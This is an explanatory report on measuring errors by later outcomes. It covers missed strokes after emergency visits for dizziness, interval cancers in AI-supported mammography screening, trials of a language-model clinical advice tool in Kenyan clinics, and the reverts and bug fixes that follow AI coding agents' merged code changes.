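Newswise (2022) published a conference abstract with preliminary figures. One expert reviewed the recordings and a short clinical summary, and a panel later settled each patient's final diagnosis. Among the 109 patients with a known diagnosis, the expert put 72.5% in the correct one of three broad categories, compared with 22.9% for the emergency doctors. Most of the improvement was in inner-ear disorders. The expert identified 69.8% of cases of benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, and the emergency doctors identified 9.3%.

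The results for stroke were much weaker. Of 14 strokes, the expert recognised eight and the emergency doctors six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The expert also sat on the panel that decided the final diagnoses, which may have made the expert's answers look more accurate. Better treatment of inner-ear disorders benefits patients, but the dizziness measure doesn't count that benefit.

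AVERT finished in March 2023, and its full results appeared on the US trial registry in December 2025. According to the registry entry, first posted in 2015 and reproduced by Syfrah (2015), the trial randomly assigned patients to usual care or to a computer-guided pathway based on the eye recordings. Its main outcomes were the accuracy of the diagnosis, the cost of tests, and medical events in the week after a correct or incorrect diagnosis; the accuracy of stroke diagnosis was only a secondary outcome. With 130 participants, the trial was far too small to show whether the pathway prevents strokes after patients go home.

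Newman-Toker has since proposed a larger trial. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Looking for Interested Site Partners for a Clinical Trial Proposal*, about 27 emergency departments would begin by scanning eligible dizzy patients and then switch, at different times, to remote specialist consultations. The trial would run from 2027 to 2032 with about 5,200 patients and would count stroke admissions after discharge as a secondary outcome. At the Medicare rate, the half of the patients seen before the switch would have only about five excess strokes. The trial would enrol people at higher risk, so there might be more, but probably too few to measure a reduction reliably. It should measure changes more reliably in its main outcomes, which are strokes correctly diagnosed and patients' quality of life.

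### Skill or a lower threshold

A department's patients can have fewer later strokes because its doctors are better at recognising strokes, or because they suspect a stroke more readily. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The next table compares three imaginary departments, each with 10,000 dizzy patients, of whom 200 have a stroke or TIA. Doctors form an impression of how likely a stroke is in each patient and act when it passes a threshold. Doctors in departments A and B are equally good at telling patients with a stroke or TIA from the rest, but those in B have a lower threshold. Doctors in C are less skilled and have the lowest threshold. A tenth of the missed patients are later admitted for a stroke.

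| Department | Strokes and TIAs found | Missed | False alarms | Excess stroke admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: skilled, high threshold | 138 | 62 | 655 | 6 |
| B: equally skilled, lower threshold | 168 | 32 | 1,555 | 3 |
| C: less skilled, lowest threshold | 168 | 32 | 3,024 | 3 |

The excess rate makes B look twice as good as A, although the only difference is that B's doctors accept 900 more false alarms to find 30 more patients. That may be worthwhile, but it doesn't make them more skilled. B and C look identical, even though C needlessly investigates nearly 1,500 more people.

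David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied this problem in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), using chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US veterans' health system. Each X-ray went more or less at random to one of the radiologists on duty, so the radiologists in a department had similar patients. The researchers counted a case as missed when a radiologist didn't diagnose pneumonia but the patient received that diagnosis within the next ten days.

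Radiologists at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rate found pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and those at the 90th percentile found it in 12.3%. The share of patients with a missed case varied much more in relative terms, from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th.

The radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, so they must have differed in skill. If they had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer cases, because each extra diagnosis would have been either a real case caught or a false alarm. Some of the later pneumonias will have begun after the X-ray, but random assignment should have spread these evenly among the radiologists.

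Chan and colleagues also suggest why the less skilled radiologists diagnosed more. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than treating someone who doesn't have it, so a radiologist who finds the images hard to read has good reason to diagnose pneumonia when in doubt. They estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. In their model, training radiologists to read the images better does more good than making them all follow the same threshold for diagnosis.

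A penalty for missed strokes could therefore lead doctors to lower their thresholds without becoming better at diagnosis. Comparing the excess rate with the share of patients investigated helps to detect this. If two departments have similar patients, and one investigates more of them but has more later strokes, its doctors are probably less skilled. If it investigates more and has fewer later strokes, the comparison is inconclusive, as with A and C.

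### Learning, ranking or neither

Almost any hospital can use later strokes for internal learning if it mainly reviews them as individual cases. A department with two early strokes in three years will learn more from those two charts than from a score of 45. Small hospitals can pool their figures to see whether early strokes become less common after training in the bedside examination, though the rate would be uncertain even for a group with 20,000 visits.

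Public comparison requires much more. The data need to include admissions to other hospitals, and all the hospitals need to code dizziness in the same way. A department needs at least 500 visits to reach a reliability of 0.7 by the developers' figures, or about 2,000 by the rougher calculation above. The developers proposed giving small hospitals their results privately, as Medicare already does with deaths after stroke. That is sensible, but the published results should also include margins of error and the shares of dizzy patients scanned and admitted. With a reliability of 0.7, nearly a third of the variation is due to chance, so placing hospitals in broad groups would be more honest than giving them a numbered ranking.

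Hospitals shouldn't use the measure to judge individual emergency doctors, because excess strokes among any one doctor's patients would typically be years apart. Comparing radiologists is more practical because each reads many X-rays and is assigned patients almost at random.

The measure is also poorly suited to setting payment until there is a proven way to prevent these strokes and a check on unnecessary scans and admissions. Among average-sized departments with an average record, a bonus for scoring below zero would reward about four in ten simply because they had no early strokes in those three years.

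## Judging medical AI by what happens to patients later

Following patients can also reveal mistakes by AI systems that read scans or advise clinicians. The method is well established in breast cancer screening, where programmes were counting missed cancers decades before they used AI. Trials of language models that advise clinicians are newer, and two trials in Kenya followed patients for only a week or two.

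### Cancers that appear between screenings

Swedish women have a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every 18 months to two years. Most get a normal result and no further tests, so nobody knows at the time which of them have a cancer the radiologists missed. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next scheduled one. Here the screening is the index visit, the interval cancer is the outcome event, and the observation window is about two years.

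A programme needs to count interval cancers to calculate its sensitivity, which is the share of cancers that screening found:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

If a programme ignored interval cancers, its measured sensitivity would always be 100%. *German mammography screening program*, an analysis of insurance claims from 2010 to 2016, counted 10,916 cancers found at screening and 4,158 interval cancers. Yearly sensitivity was between about 70% and 72%.

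Not every interval cancer was missed at screening. In *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme* (1989), Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues re-examined the mammograms of 158 Dutch patients with interval cancers. Screening had missed 26% of the cancers through a technical fault or a reader's error. Another 16% didn't show on an X-ray even at diagnosis, and 58% were visible at diagnosis but the earlier mammogram had shown nothing suspicious. A later re-reading cited in *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* found that about 35% had been overlooked. Most interval cancers would therefore still occur even if radiologists overlooked nothing.

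The timing of diagnosis is also less helpful than it is for strokes, which cluster soon after a missed warning. About two thirds of the interval cancers in the German data appeared in the second year, when new and growing tumours had had more time to cause symptoms, so there is no later period with few cases from which to estimate a base rate.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

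The table omits 19 women whom the researchers excluded. The counts of cancers found at screening come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
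|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the difference in interval cancers was not. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In groups of this size, that range equals 37 fewer to 15 more interval cancers.

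The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading raised the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The upper limit of 18% is just below that margin, so the result is good evidence that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but weak evidence that the AI prevented any. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), but chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 20.

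### How sensitivity can rise without a clear fall in interval cancers

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because people were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 17 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group.

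Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, at the next screening or after it. Others may be due to chance. The rest may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime.

All of these raise sensitivity, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. With the AI group's 82 interval cancers and the standard group's 262 detections, sensitivity would have been 76.2%. With the AI group's 338 detections and the standard group's 93 interval cancers, it would have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore came from the extra detections.

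Overdiagnosis would inflate sensitivity but not change the interval cancer rate. Suppose radiologists in the standard group had also found 50 harmless cancers. Sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.0%, while the number of interval cancers would have stayed at 93. Fifty women would have had treatment they didn't need, and counting later cancers can't detect that harm.

Andersen, Törnberg and colleagues (2014), in *A simple way to measure the burden of interval cancers*, describe an older measure that avoids this distortion. It divides the interval cancer rate by the rate of breast cancer expected without screening. That expected rate is hard to estimate once a programme has run for years, because few comparable women remain unscreened and breast cancer rates change over time.

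The Swedish trial also had no unscreened group, but comparing the two ways of reading doesn't require one. The expected rate should be the same in both groups, so it cancels out, and the older measure falls by 12% whatever that rate is. The share of cancers missed according to the sensitivity formula falls by 26%, from 26.2% to 19.5%. The 26% is a fair measure of the benefit only if finding the extra cancers mattered to the women who had them.

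There is some evidence that it did. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers raise the most concern about overdiagnosis, but Hernström and colleagues found 12 more in situ cancers of the highest grade and no increase in the lowest. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is only partly convincing, because a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm could fit the same description, and only 21 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the more aggressive subtypes.

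If radiologists read both groups' mammograms the same way in the next round of screening, the results could help show whether AI found cancers early or overdiagnosed them. If it found them early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round. Overdiagnosis would not produce this difference, at least if ordinary screening would not have found the overdiagnosed cancers either.

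### How many interval cancers AI could prevent

AI can reduce interval cancers only by helping radiologists with images that contain some sign of disease. If radiologists overlooked about 35% of the standard group's 93 interval cancers, they missed about 33. A reduction of 11 would then be a third of the overlooked cancers, a much larger effect than the 12% reduction in all interval cancers. But the confidence interval includes both preventing all 33 and preventing none.

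*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* cites the Dutch DENSE trial, in which inviting women with very dense breast tissue to have an MRI halved their interval cancers. Among those who had the MRI, the reduction was more than 80%. The 50% figure is the safer estimate of the invitation's effect, because women who accept may differ from those who decline.

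Later cancers can also show whether a new version of a program is better at detecting the cancers that screening misses. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Norwegian researchers ran an old and a new version on past mammograms. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had failed to find, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. A developer who tested only on cancers found at screening would have seen clear progress without learning that it didn't extend to interval cancers.

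The Swedish trial used the old version in that comparison. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, an interim analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women compared detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000. The count of interval cancers came much later because it required two years of follow-up, and by then hospitals may be using different software.

### Advice from a language model in Kenyan clinics

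Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor and often has nobody senior to consult. Penda developed AI Consult, a tool that sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. The tool displays green if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician makes the final decision.

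*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. In each clinic, Penda gave the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and Penda phoned patients after eight days. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

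*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a further randomised trial, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the staff who phoned the patients nor the physicians who judged the reported events knew which clinicians had used the tool.

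| Study | Measure | With the tool | Without it | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Diagnostic errors, according to graders | About 29% | About 35% | 16% fewer (7% to 24%) |
| 2025 | Not feeling better after eight days | 3.8% | 4.3% | No significant difference |
| 2025 | Unplanned return to Penda | 6.0% | 6.2% | No significant difference |
| 2026 | Appropriate diagnosis, according to graders | Higher | Lower | Odds 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36) |
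| 2026 | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | Adjusted odds 0.77 times as high (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 2026 | Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | Adjusted odds 0.77 times as high (0.30 to 1.94) |

In both studies, graders saw better diagnoses, but neither study found a clear difference in how patients fared.

### Why graders and patients gave different answers

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the diagnosis is wrong. In the 2025 study, the tool avoided a diagnostic error in about 5.5% of visits. If each avoided error lowered the patient's chance of still feeling ill by five percentage points, the share of patients still ill would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points. Reliably detecting such a small drop would take roughly 80,000 answers in each group, and Penda had fewer than 8,000.

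The graders may also have overestimated the improvement. They could judge only what the clinicians wrote, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examined a child carefully but wrote little could look worse than an equally careful one who wrote more. In the 2026 trial, graders also preferred the treatment plans of clinicians with the tool, but more specific measures, such as correct antibiotic use or new diagnoses of high blood pressure, did not clearly improve. Some of those comparisons involved few patients.

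Patients' later behaviour can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had been given unsuitable medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had been given only suitable ones. They suggest that patients were happier when they got the medicine they expected, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that used visits elsewhere as its outcome event could penalise clinicians who refused to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

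Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and, with the tool's help, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The clinical officer believed she would have sent the child home without the tool. If she had done so and the child had stayed well for two weeks, the trial's main outcome might not have included the missed diagnosis.

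Clinicians didn't always take the advice, which would have weakened any effect on patients. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%.

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. It estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. A trial could need more than 100,000 patients to reliably detect a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

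### Why random assignment settles the base rate

Without a control group, researchers have to estimate the base rate. Random assignment removes this problem because the base rate should be about the same in both groups.

Suppose each group has 10,000 patients, of whom 150 will get worse however good their care is. Clinical errors cause another 50 patients to get worse in the control group and 30 in the AI group. The totals are 200 and 180, so the AI prevented 20 bad outcomes. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the base rate of 150. If they had only the AI group and wrongly estimated the base rate at 130, they would attribute 50 bad outcomes to errors instead of 30.

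The 150 unavoidable cases in each group still make the result less precise. The standard error of the difference is about 19 patients, the square root of 380, so the trial could easily miss a true difference of 20. If only the avoidable cases were counted, 50 in one group and 30 in the other, the standard error would be about nine. Excluding events that couldn't have resulted from an error makes a trial more precise, as long as the people who decide which events to exclude don't know which group each patient was in.

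Chance can also leave the groups unbalanced, especially when researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients. In the 2026 Kenyan trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted result leaned in the tool's favour. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without it.

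Suppose a tool reduces failures by a fifth in each of two clinics, but most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where failures are more common. The combined results could then show a higher failure rate with the tool than without it.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
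| Both clinics | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, and the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. Their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic's estimate had been calculated separately. Assigning equal numbers of clinicians within each clinic, as Penda did in 2025, helps prevent the imbalance.

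Random assignment also can't make up for missing outcomes. In the 2025 study, only about 39% of patients answered the eight-day call, and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. The 2026 trial lost track of about 1% of patients, 61 in the group with the tool and 29 in the group without it. Even this small loss could matter because the groups' failure counts differed by only eight.

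A trial measures the difference between two groups, not the total number of errors in either. If a radiologist and a program overlook the same cancers, adding the program won't change the number of interval cancers. Reviewers would still have to re-read the earlier mammograms to find out how many cancers both had missed.

Once a clinic gives a tool to all its clinicians, it loses its control group and has to estimate the base rate again. It can delay this by introducing the tool to clinicians in random order, and it can run the tool silently for those still waiting, as Penda did in 2025. The silent tool raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain who later died. By following all patients with a silent red alert, a clinic could learn how often these alerts come before harm, though it would need a rule for stepping in when an alert suggested immediate danger.

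## Reverts, bug fixes and failures after AI-written code is accepted

Programmers keep a much more detailed history of their work than doctors do. A version-control system stores every edit to a program with its date and author, so programmers can often trace a fault that appears months later to the edit that caused it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used these histories to track what happened to AI agents' code after people accepted it.

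### From a code change to a production failure

A code change is a set of edits that a person or an agent submits together. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it is often submitted as a pull request, a request for a project to adopt the edits. The table pairs what can happen to a change afterward with the medical terms used so far.

| Software | What happens | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
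| Code change | A person or an agent edits the program | The diagnosis at the index visit |
| Review | Automatic tests run, and often another person reads the edits | Tests and a senior doctor's check before the patient goes home |
| Merging | Someone accepts the edits into the project's main copy | Discharge |
| Bug fix | A later change corrects a fault | A later doctor corrects the diagnosis |
| Revert | A later change undoes the earlier one | A later doctor withdraws the diagnosis and stops the treatment |
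| Production failure | The program fails while people are using it | Admission for a stroke |

In software, work is delivered when it is merged, and the last three rows are possible outcome events. A production failure is the strongest evidence of an error, but public code histories rarely record one. Fixes and reverts are easier to count, but they happen only if somebody notices a problem and acts on it. A team may also revert sound code, for example because it has postponed a launch.

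### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, described a method, now called SZZ after their initials, that works backwards from a bug fix. Like the medical look-back design, SZZ starts from the later event, but it points to a particular earlier change, while the medical design gives only a rate.

Programmers often put a bug's number in the commit message for its fix, so a program can find fixes by searching the messages for these numbers and checking them against the project's list of bugs. It then compares the file before and after each fix to see which old lines the fix changed or deleted, and uses the version-control system to find the last change to each of those lines before the fix. The method normally rules out changes made after someone reported the bug, because they can't have caused it.

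In Śliwerski and colleagues' example, someone reported bug 42233 on 3 April 2003. The fix changed two lines of a file and deleted another.

| Line the fix touched | Last changed before the fix | Could this change have caused the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 February 2003 | Yes |
| 40 | 23 May 2003 | No, the bug had already been reported |
| 60 | 10 June 2003 | No, the bug had already been reported |

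That leaves the February change, which had introduced a division by zero.

Śliwerski and colleagues applied the method to two large projects, the programming tool Eclipse and the web browser Mozilla. About 11% of the changes to files in Eclipse led to a later fix, compared with about 42% in Mozilla. If agents' work in one project needs more fixes than people's work in another, the difference could therefore come more from the projects than from who wrote the code.

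### Where the tracing goes wrong

Cosmetic edits can lead the method to the wrong change. If someone had re-indented line 20 in March, the method would have traced the bug to that harmless edit. The fix may also tidy up lines unrelated to the bug. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites evidence that about 20% of the lines removed in bug fixes are removed for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does.

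Bugs of omission, like questions a doctor never asked, leave nothing to trace. If a programmer forgot to check for an empty file, the fix adds the missing check without changing any old line.

Other errors come from the records. Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of Eclipse's fixed bugs and 55% of Mozilla's to a change. A study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that a third of the bug reports in five projects were mislabeled, for example because they were requests for new features. A line of code may also have been correct when written but stopped working after another program changed, much as a disease can begin after the index visit.

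Errors like these matter most when they affect agents and people differently. In one test, a keyword search for security-related changes used "auth", as in "authentication", but also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their work. These mistaken matches created a false difference between agents' code and people's. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSZZ*, use an AI agent to do the tracing.

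### Errors that show before merging

Many mistakes don't appear in a project's history because someone or something catches them first, as when the agent corrects a fault before saving its work. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined transcripts of an agent's working sessions on a program written entirely by AI. Of 105 occasions on which the agent wrote code, 15 led to a failed test, but only four of those failures came from faults in the program's own logic.

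Reviewers find more problems before the code is merged. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 45% of 475 merged pull requests from agents had needed revision first. Nearly half of those revisions fixed bugs.

In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) followed code at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. Changes written mainly by AI failed to build about 1.3 times as often as changes written by people, and drew 1.9 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before merging. Some of the difference is due to size, because the typical AI change was 89 lines long and the typical human change was 33.

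Agents look better than people on some checks. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) searched for edits that could break other programs relying on the code, and found them in 3.5% of agents' patches and 7.4% of people's.

Rejection is a poor measure of error because some rejections reflect a project's workflow, not a fault in the code, as *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found after inspecting 717 agent pull requests. Acceptance can be just as poor a measure, since it often involves no second person. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same user submitted and merged 78% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 58% of people's.

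### How long agents' code lasts

Much of the research on what happens after AI-written code is merged uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025, so the agents in it are more than a year old. AIDev also covers some agents poorly. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched for other traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that AIDev missed 79% of the projects using it.

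One worry was that projects might merge agents' code quickly and soon have to rewrite it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this on 1,470 merged pull requests from agents and 1,332 from people in the same 215 projects. The study tracked each added line until someone changed or deleted it, with at least five months of follow-up.

The hazard ratio for changes to agents' lines compared with people's was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). A ratio below 1 means agents' lines changed more slowly. The difference came from agents that work under closer supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks, the ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference.

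These figures give every pull request equal weight. Suppose one pull request adds 10,000 lines, all reformatted a week later, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody changes. Then 91% of the lines have changed, but the average across pull requests is only 1%. When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

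Xia and Miller (2026, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and also found no clear difference, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45). But a study by Popescu and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, found that people's code lasted longer than every agent's. That study counted a set of edits as surviving only if all its lines were intact up to three weeks later, which is less likely for a larger set.

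Rahman and colleagues analysed their own data in 88 ways to see how much such choices matter. Code from the more closely supervised agents almost never appeared to change sooner than people's. Devin's code appeared to change sooner in 15 of 22 cross-project analyses that treated every line as independent, but in only three after accounting for single edits that can change thousands of lines in a project at once. So there is little evidence that agents' code is changed sooner than people's.

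However, the survival of a line of code is weak evidence of its quality. A faulty line can survive because nobody runs it, and developers may change a good line to add a new feature.

### Reverts

A revert is a clearer sign of a problem than an ordinary edit. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days. Khosravani and Mockus compared agents' commits (saved sets of edits) with people's commits in the same projects.

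| Study | Agent | Agent's changes reverted | People's changes reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

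In Kraishan's study, only the differences for Codex and Devin were statistically significant. All his revert rates are probably too high. He took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched for later commits to it whose messages mentioned a revert. In a file that changes often, some of those reverts would have undone somebody else's work.

The Codex comparison is also less like-for-like than it looks. The human pull requests came from 810 projects in which agents opened 9,750 pull requests in total. Kraishan's revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. If those projects revert less code in general, Codex would look better than it is.

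The company that Tran and colleagues studied reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones, even though the AI changes were larger and had caused more trouble in review. They suggest that tests and reviewers had already caught the worst errors. A low revert rate may therefore be due more to careful checking than to the quality of the code.

### Later bug fixes

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used a look-forward design. It started from merged pull requests in AIDev and searched the next 30 days for fixes that touched the same file. A language model, checked against human judgments, then classified whether each fix corrected the earlier change.

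The model confirmed a fix for 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes came in the first week, just as strokes come early after a missed warning.

The gap may be partly an artefact of the data. The researchers looked for fixes only among pull requests in AIDev, which has relatively few from people, about eight per project over six months. People wrote 89% of the fixes found for human changes, but only 27% of those found for agents' changes. Any missing fixes would therefore mostly have been to people's work, and their absence would make that work look better than it was.

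Xia and Miller had a fuller record because they collected every commit in the projects they studied. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of the lines written by people. The rate for agents was 1.51 times the rate for people, with an interval of 1.06 to 2.16.

Rahman and colleagues doubt that this difference is reliable, because it depends on how researchers decide what counts as a bug fix. One commit message in their data began with "fix", but the commit only restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic check. They had language models classify 5,300 later commits and corrected the results using 618 human labels. Bug fixes made up about 24% of the later changes, whether agents or people had written the original code. But their data came mostly from Copilot, Codex and Devin in 2025, so the true difference may have been larger in Xia and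 Miller's projects.

Khosravani and Mockus found the opposite pattern with a rough version of SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, they checked who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change a third as often as expected from its share of all commits. This result probably understates the agent's errors because it leaves out bug fixes by agents. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents.

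Khosravani and Mockus also compared their shortcut with line-by-line tracing in 357 cases, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether AI or a person was responsible. But line-by-line tracing attributed only 1.1% of those cases to AI, so always answering "a person" would have matched it just as often.

The two studies that follow changes forward to a fix both found more fixes for agents' changes than for people's. They are better evidence than the rough tracing, but neither study's interval rules out a very small difference.

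### Security flaws

Most studies of security flaws scan the code as it enters the project, so they measure errors that a reviewer with the same tool could have found. Kraishan searched for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller used a more elaborate scanner and found 1.14 times as many warnings per line in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. The studies used different tools, projects and units, so both results could be correct. Neither study shows that anyone could exploit the flaws.

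Evidence of flaws that surfaced later is more limited. Xia and Miller found that later security fixes changed lines written by agents 1.2 times as often as lines written by people, but the interval ran from 0.82 to 1.75. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which automatic scanners identified problems that agents had introduced, and 22.7% of those problems were still in the latest version of the code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly listed security flaws. It found that defects introduced by AI lasted longer where review was shallow.

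### Faults that appear only in use

A test with a few sample records can't show how a program will perform on millions of real ones. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company that took over about 241,000 lines of code first built with an AI agent. Many of the defects appeared only when the program handled real data under a normal workload. There was no similar human-written program to compare it with.

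Tran and colleagues compared functions written mostly by AI with functions written mostly by people over a year. Computing time grew by about 31% for the AI-written functions and 25% for the human-written ones, and memory use grew by 36% and 25% respectively. This was probably because AI more often copied data needlessly and wrote its own loops instead of calling the company's faster shared code. This waste doesn't make a program give wrong answers, so nobody has an urgent reason to revert the code, and a count of reverts would leave it out.

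### Whether agents get easier tasks

All of these comparisons are observational, so agents and people may have been doing different work. Suppose that 1% of documentation changes and 5% of new features need a later fix, whoever writes them. An author whose work is 70% documentation and 30% features would have a fix rate of 2.2%, and one with the reverse mix would have a rate of 3.8%. That gap is about as large as the one Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found between people and agents.

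Some evidence suggests that agents get easier work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the most common topics among 9,428 agent pull requests were documentation, updates to outside software, and tests. *AI Code in the Wild* found that people still wrote most of the core logic and the settings that matter most for security. If agents usually get simpler tasks, an equal rate of later fixes would mean they make more errors than people on comparable work.

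Khosravani and Mockus report that 43% of agents' pull requests in AIDev added features, compared with 29% of people's. New features may need more fixes than routine work, which could explain some of the higher rate for agents. The "feature" label doesn't measure difficulty, however, since a feature can be a single button or a new payment system.

The mix of tasks also varies by agent. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 42% of Copilot's pull requests were bug fixes, while 53% of Claude Code's added features. A ranking of agents by revert rate could therefore partly reflect what people ask each one to do.

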